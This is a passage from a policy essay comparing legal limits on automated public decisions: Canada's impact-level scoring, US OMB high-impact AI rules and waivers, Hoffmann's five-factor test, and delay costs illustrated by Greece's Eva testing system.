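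The questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* determines a system's level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and a system needs more than half of those points to reach Level III. The questions about the decision and its effects are worth only 60 points, so a system with the worst possible answers to them and no points elsewhere would score 36 percent. That is Level II, where the system could decide without a person. The score therefore does not guarantee that a person decides whenever an error would be irreversible. This gap may seldom matter, because a real organ allocator would gain further points for using health data.

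A department can also deduct 15 percent from its own risk score if it earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards. A system with 95 risk points would then fall from 56 percent, in Level III, to 48 percent, in Level II. Safeguards such as consultation and better data reduce the risk of error, but they do not make a wrong refusal easier to undo. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that knows little about its system may therefore face looser rules than one that has studied its system carefully.

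The directive protects people best against a department that automates a serious decision without noticing how serious it is. It offers less protection against a misspecified objective, because the official who makes the final decision at Level IV may see only a ranking and have no way to tell that the weights behind it are wrong. Canada's provinces run most of the country's health care, so the directive also does not reach most treatment decisions.

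### The US budget office's rules

In the US, the "high-impact" label in agencies' AI inventories also triggers safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies the label by default to AI used as a principal basis for allocating care under public insurance or controlling the costs of health insurance. An official who thinks a system shouldn't have the label has to explain why in writing. Medicare's WISeR model, in which companies use AI to review requests for treatment, would probably qualify.

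Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it and assess its expected benefits and harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. If it cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI.

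The signature is useful because it identifies somebody who can answer for the decision. But the memo does not explicitly require anyone to state how a system balances conflicting aims. An agency could carefully test an allocator whose weight on fairness no one had chosen, and nobody would have to say whether that weight was right. The requirements also exclude software that follows only human-written rules, so they would not apply to a program like the one that wrongly ended Medicaid coverage in Tennessee, even if a federal agency ran it.

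An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the requirements for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The National Archives says it will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Small, temporary pilots are exempt without a waiver.

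Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results among the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and stopped using four others. HHS, which had listed more AI uses than any other agency, did not answer FedScoop's questions or publish an updated inventory.

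Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Some agencies relabelled systems instead. The Department of Energy removed two AI assistants from the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well have been correct, since office assistants are seldom used to make important decisions. But relabelling a system removes every requirement, whereas a waiver removes only the ones it names and has to be renewed. An agency that finds the rules inconvenient therefore has more reason to dispute the label than to ask for a waiver.

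### Asking whether to use AI at all

Hoffmann, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center in August 2026, objects that federal assessments assume an agency will use AI and ask only how to reduce the risks. She wants health agencies to decide first whether AI should make or support a decision at all. They would consider five factors:

- whose interests are at stake and what harm they could suffer
- what kind of decision it is, including how far it depends on values
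- what the technology can do and how it tends to fail
- what part people would play, and whether the law allows that division of authority
- which other legal duties apply, such as due process and civil rights

If an agency concluded that the benefits of a high-impact use of AI outweighed the risks, it would ask the public to comment on its reasoning.

Her criticism is slightly too strong. The budget office requires agencies to compare an AI system's expected benefits with those of their existing methods, and to stop using AI whose risks they cannot control. But agencies usually make that comparison after choosing a system, when staff and suppliers already have an interest in going ahead. Making the comparison earlier would help. In Arkansas, the second and fourth factors might have led officials to ask why software should replace nurses who could see what each person needed.

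Hoffmann's five factors do not include a rule for weighing one against another. Two agencies could agree about every factor and still reach opposite conclusions, so the framework itself only partly defines the objective. The agency applying the factors would also be the one that wants the software. Public comment would make a weak analysis easier to challenge, and a court could ask whether the agency had considered each factor. A legislature could go further and list decisions that agencies may not automate without new legislation.

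### Comparing the limits

The table adds limits from earlier cases: the expiry clause on the lung score, the referral of patients whose ranking depends on a disputed weight, and the cap on an agent's choices.

| Limit | What people must know about the aims | Errors for which it works best | Who can widen the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow aim and fixed budget, as with Eva | One measurable aim that covers what matters | Small, reversible and quick to appear | Officials who set the aim and budget |
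| Reserved shares | The aims and a share for each | Neglect of one group or aim | Officials who set the shares |
| Canada's impact levels | Little, but the likely effects must be clear | Reversible ones, if the computer decides alone | The department, partly through its own answers, or ministers at Level IV |
| US high-impact rules | The system's purpose and expected benefit | Ones that testing or monitoring can detect | The agency, by waiver or relabelling |
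| Hoffmann's five factors | How far the decision depends on values | Serious or irreversible ones that justify not using AI | The agency, after public comment |
| Expiry clause | Little | Ones that appear before the authority ends | Whoever can vote to renew it |
| Referral to a person | The range of weights the law permits | Irreversible ones, if there is time to decide | Whoever sets the range |
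| Cap on choices | Roughly how far the system's choices may be biased | Large ones in a known direction | Whoever sets the cap |

The last column matters most to a legislature that does not trust an agency's judgement. Under the US rules, the agency that wants to use a system decides both how to label it and whether to grant a waiver. Canada's Level IV is stricter because ministers outside the department must approve the system, but the department's own answers help determine whether the system reaches that level.

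A health department can also combine these limits. For example, it could give a learning system a fixed number of tests, reserve a share for each town, and let the system's authority expire after three months. The department would then need to know only the smallest acceptable share for each town, not exactly how much weight to give fairness.

### Whether limits cost lives through delay

Critics can argue that limits do most harm in an emergency, when each week of review delays a better system. Eva's results partly support this argument. Suppose Greece had required a 45-day public consultation before using Eva, and had tested travellers at random in the meantime. On the rough figures above, Eva found five more infected travellers a day than random testing, so Greece would have missed about 225. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* reports that Greece was already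 targeting its tests when it reopened to tourists in July, so the real loss would probably have been smaller. Nobody has estimated how many deaths those infections would have caused.

Compulsory sign-off would also have taken 90 hours of officials' time a day, even at one minute for each of Eva's 5,400 daily tests. Officials had no more information about most travellers than Eva used, so they could hardly have improved its choices.

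The limits that Greece actually imposed caused much less delay. The testing budgets caused none, because Eva could calculate its choices within them. Human decisions about the grey list could have caused some, but travellers needed a week's notice of any change anyway. The researchers met officials twice a week, so waiting for the next meeting would have added a few days at most. Even with officials in charge, Greece acted on Eva's warnings early enough to keep out additional infected travellers, about 7 percent as many as Eva caught. Published case counts typically lagged nine days behind infections among travellers, so relying on them would probably have caused a longer delay than asking officials to decide.

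Other limits may have reduced Eva's accuracy. The designers left occupation off the form because asking about it seemed too intrusive, although it might have helped to predict infection. They chose simple estimates partly so that officials could understand them. Nobody knows how many infections Eva missed because of these choices, but officials might have trusted a more intrusive or opaque system less and made less use of its warnings.

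The objection about delay is therefore much stronger against reviews before launch and approval of every case than against limits on what a system may decide. A legislature can reduce the delay from reviews before launch by letting an agency start with a small pilot that expires unless the agency consults the public and wins approval to continue. This works well for border tests, because officials learn within days whether the system is finding infections. It is less suitable for organ allocation, because a new formula can cause deaths that take a year or more to distinguish from chance, so starting early can cause deaths as well as prevent them.
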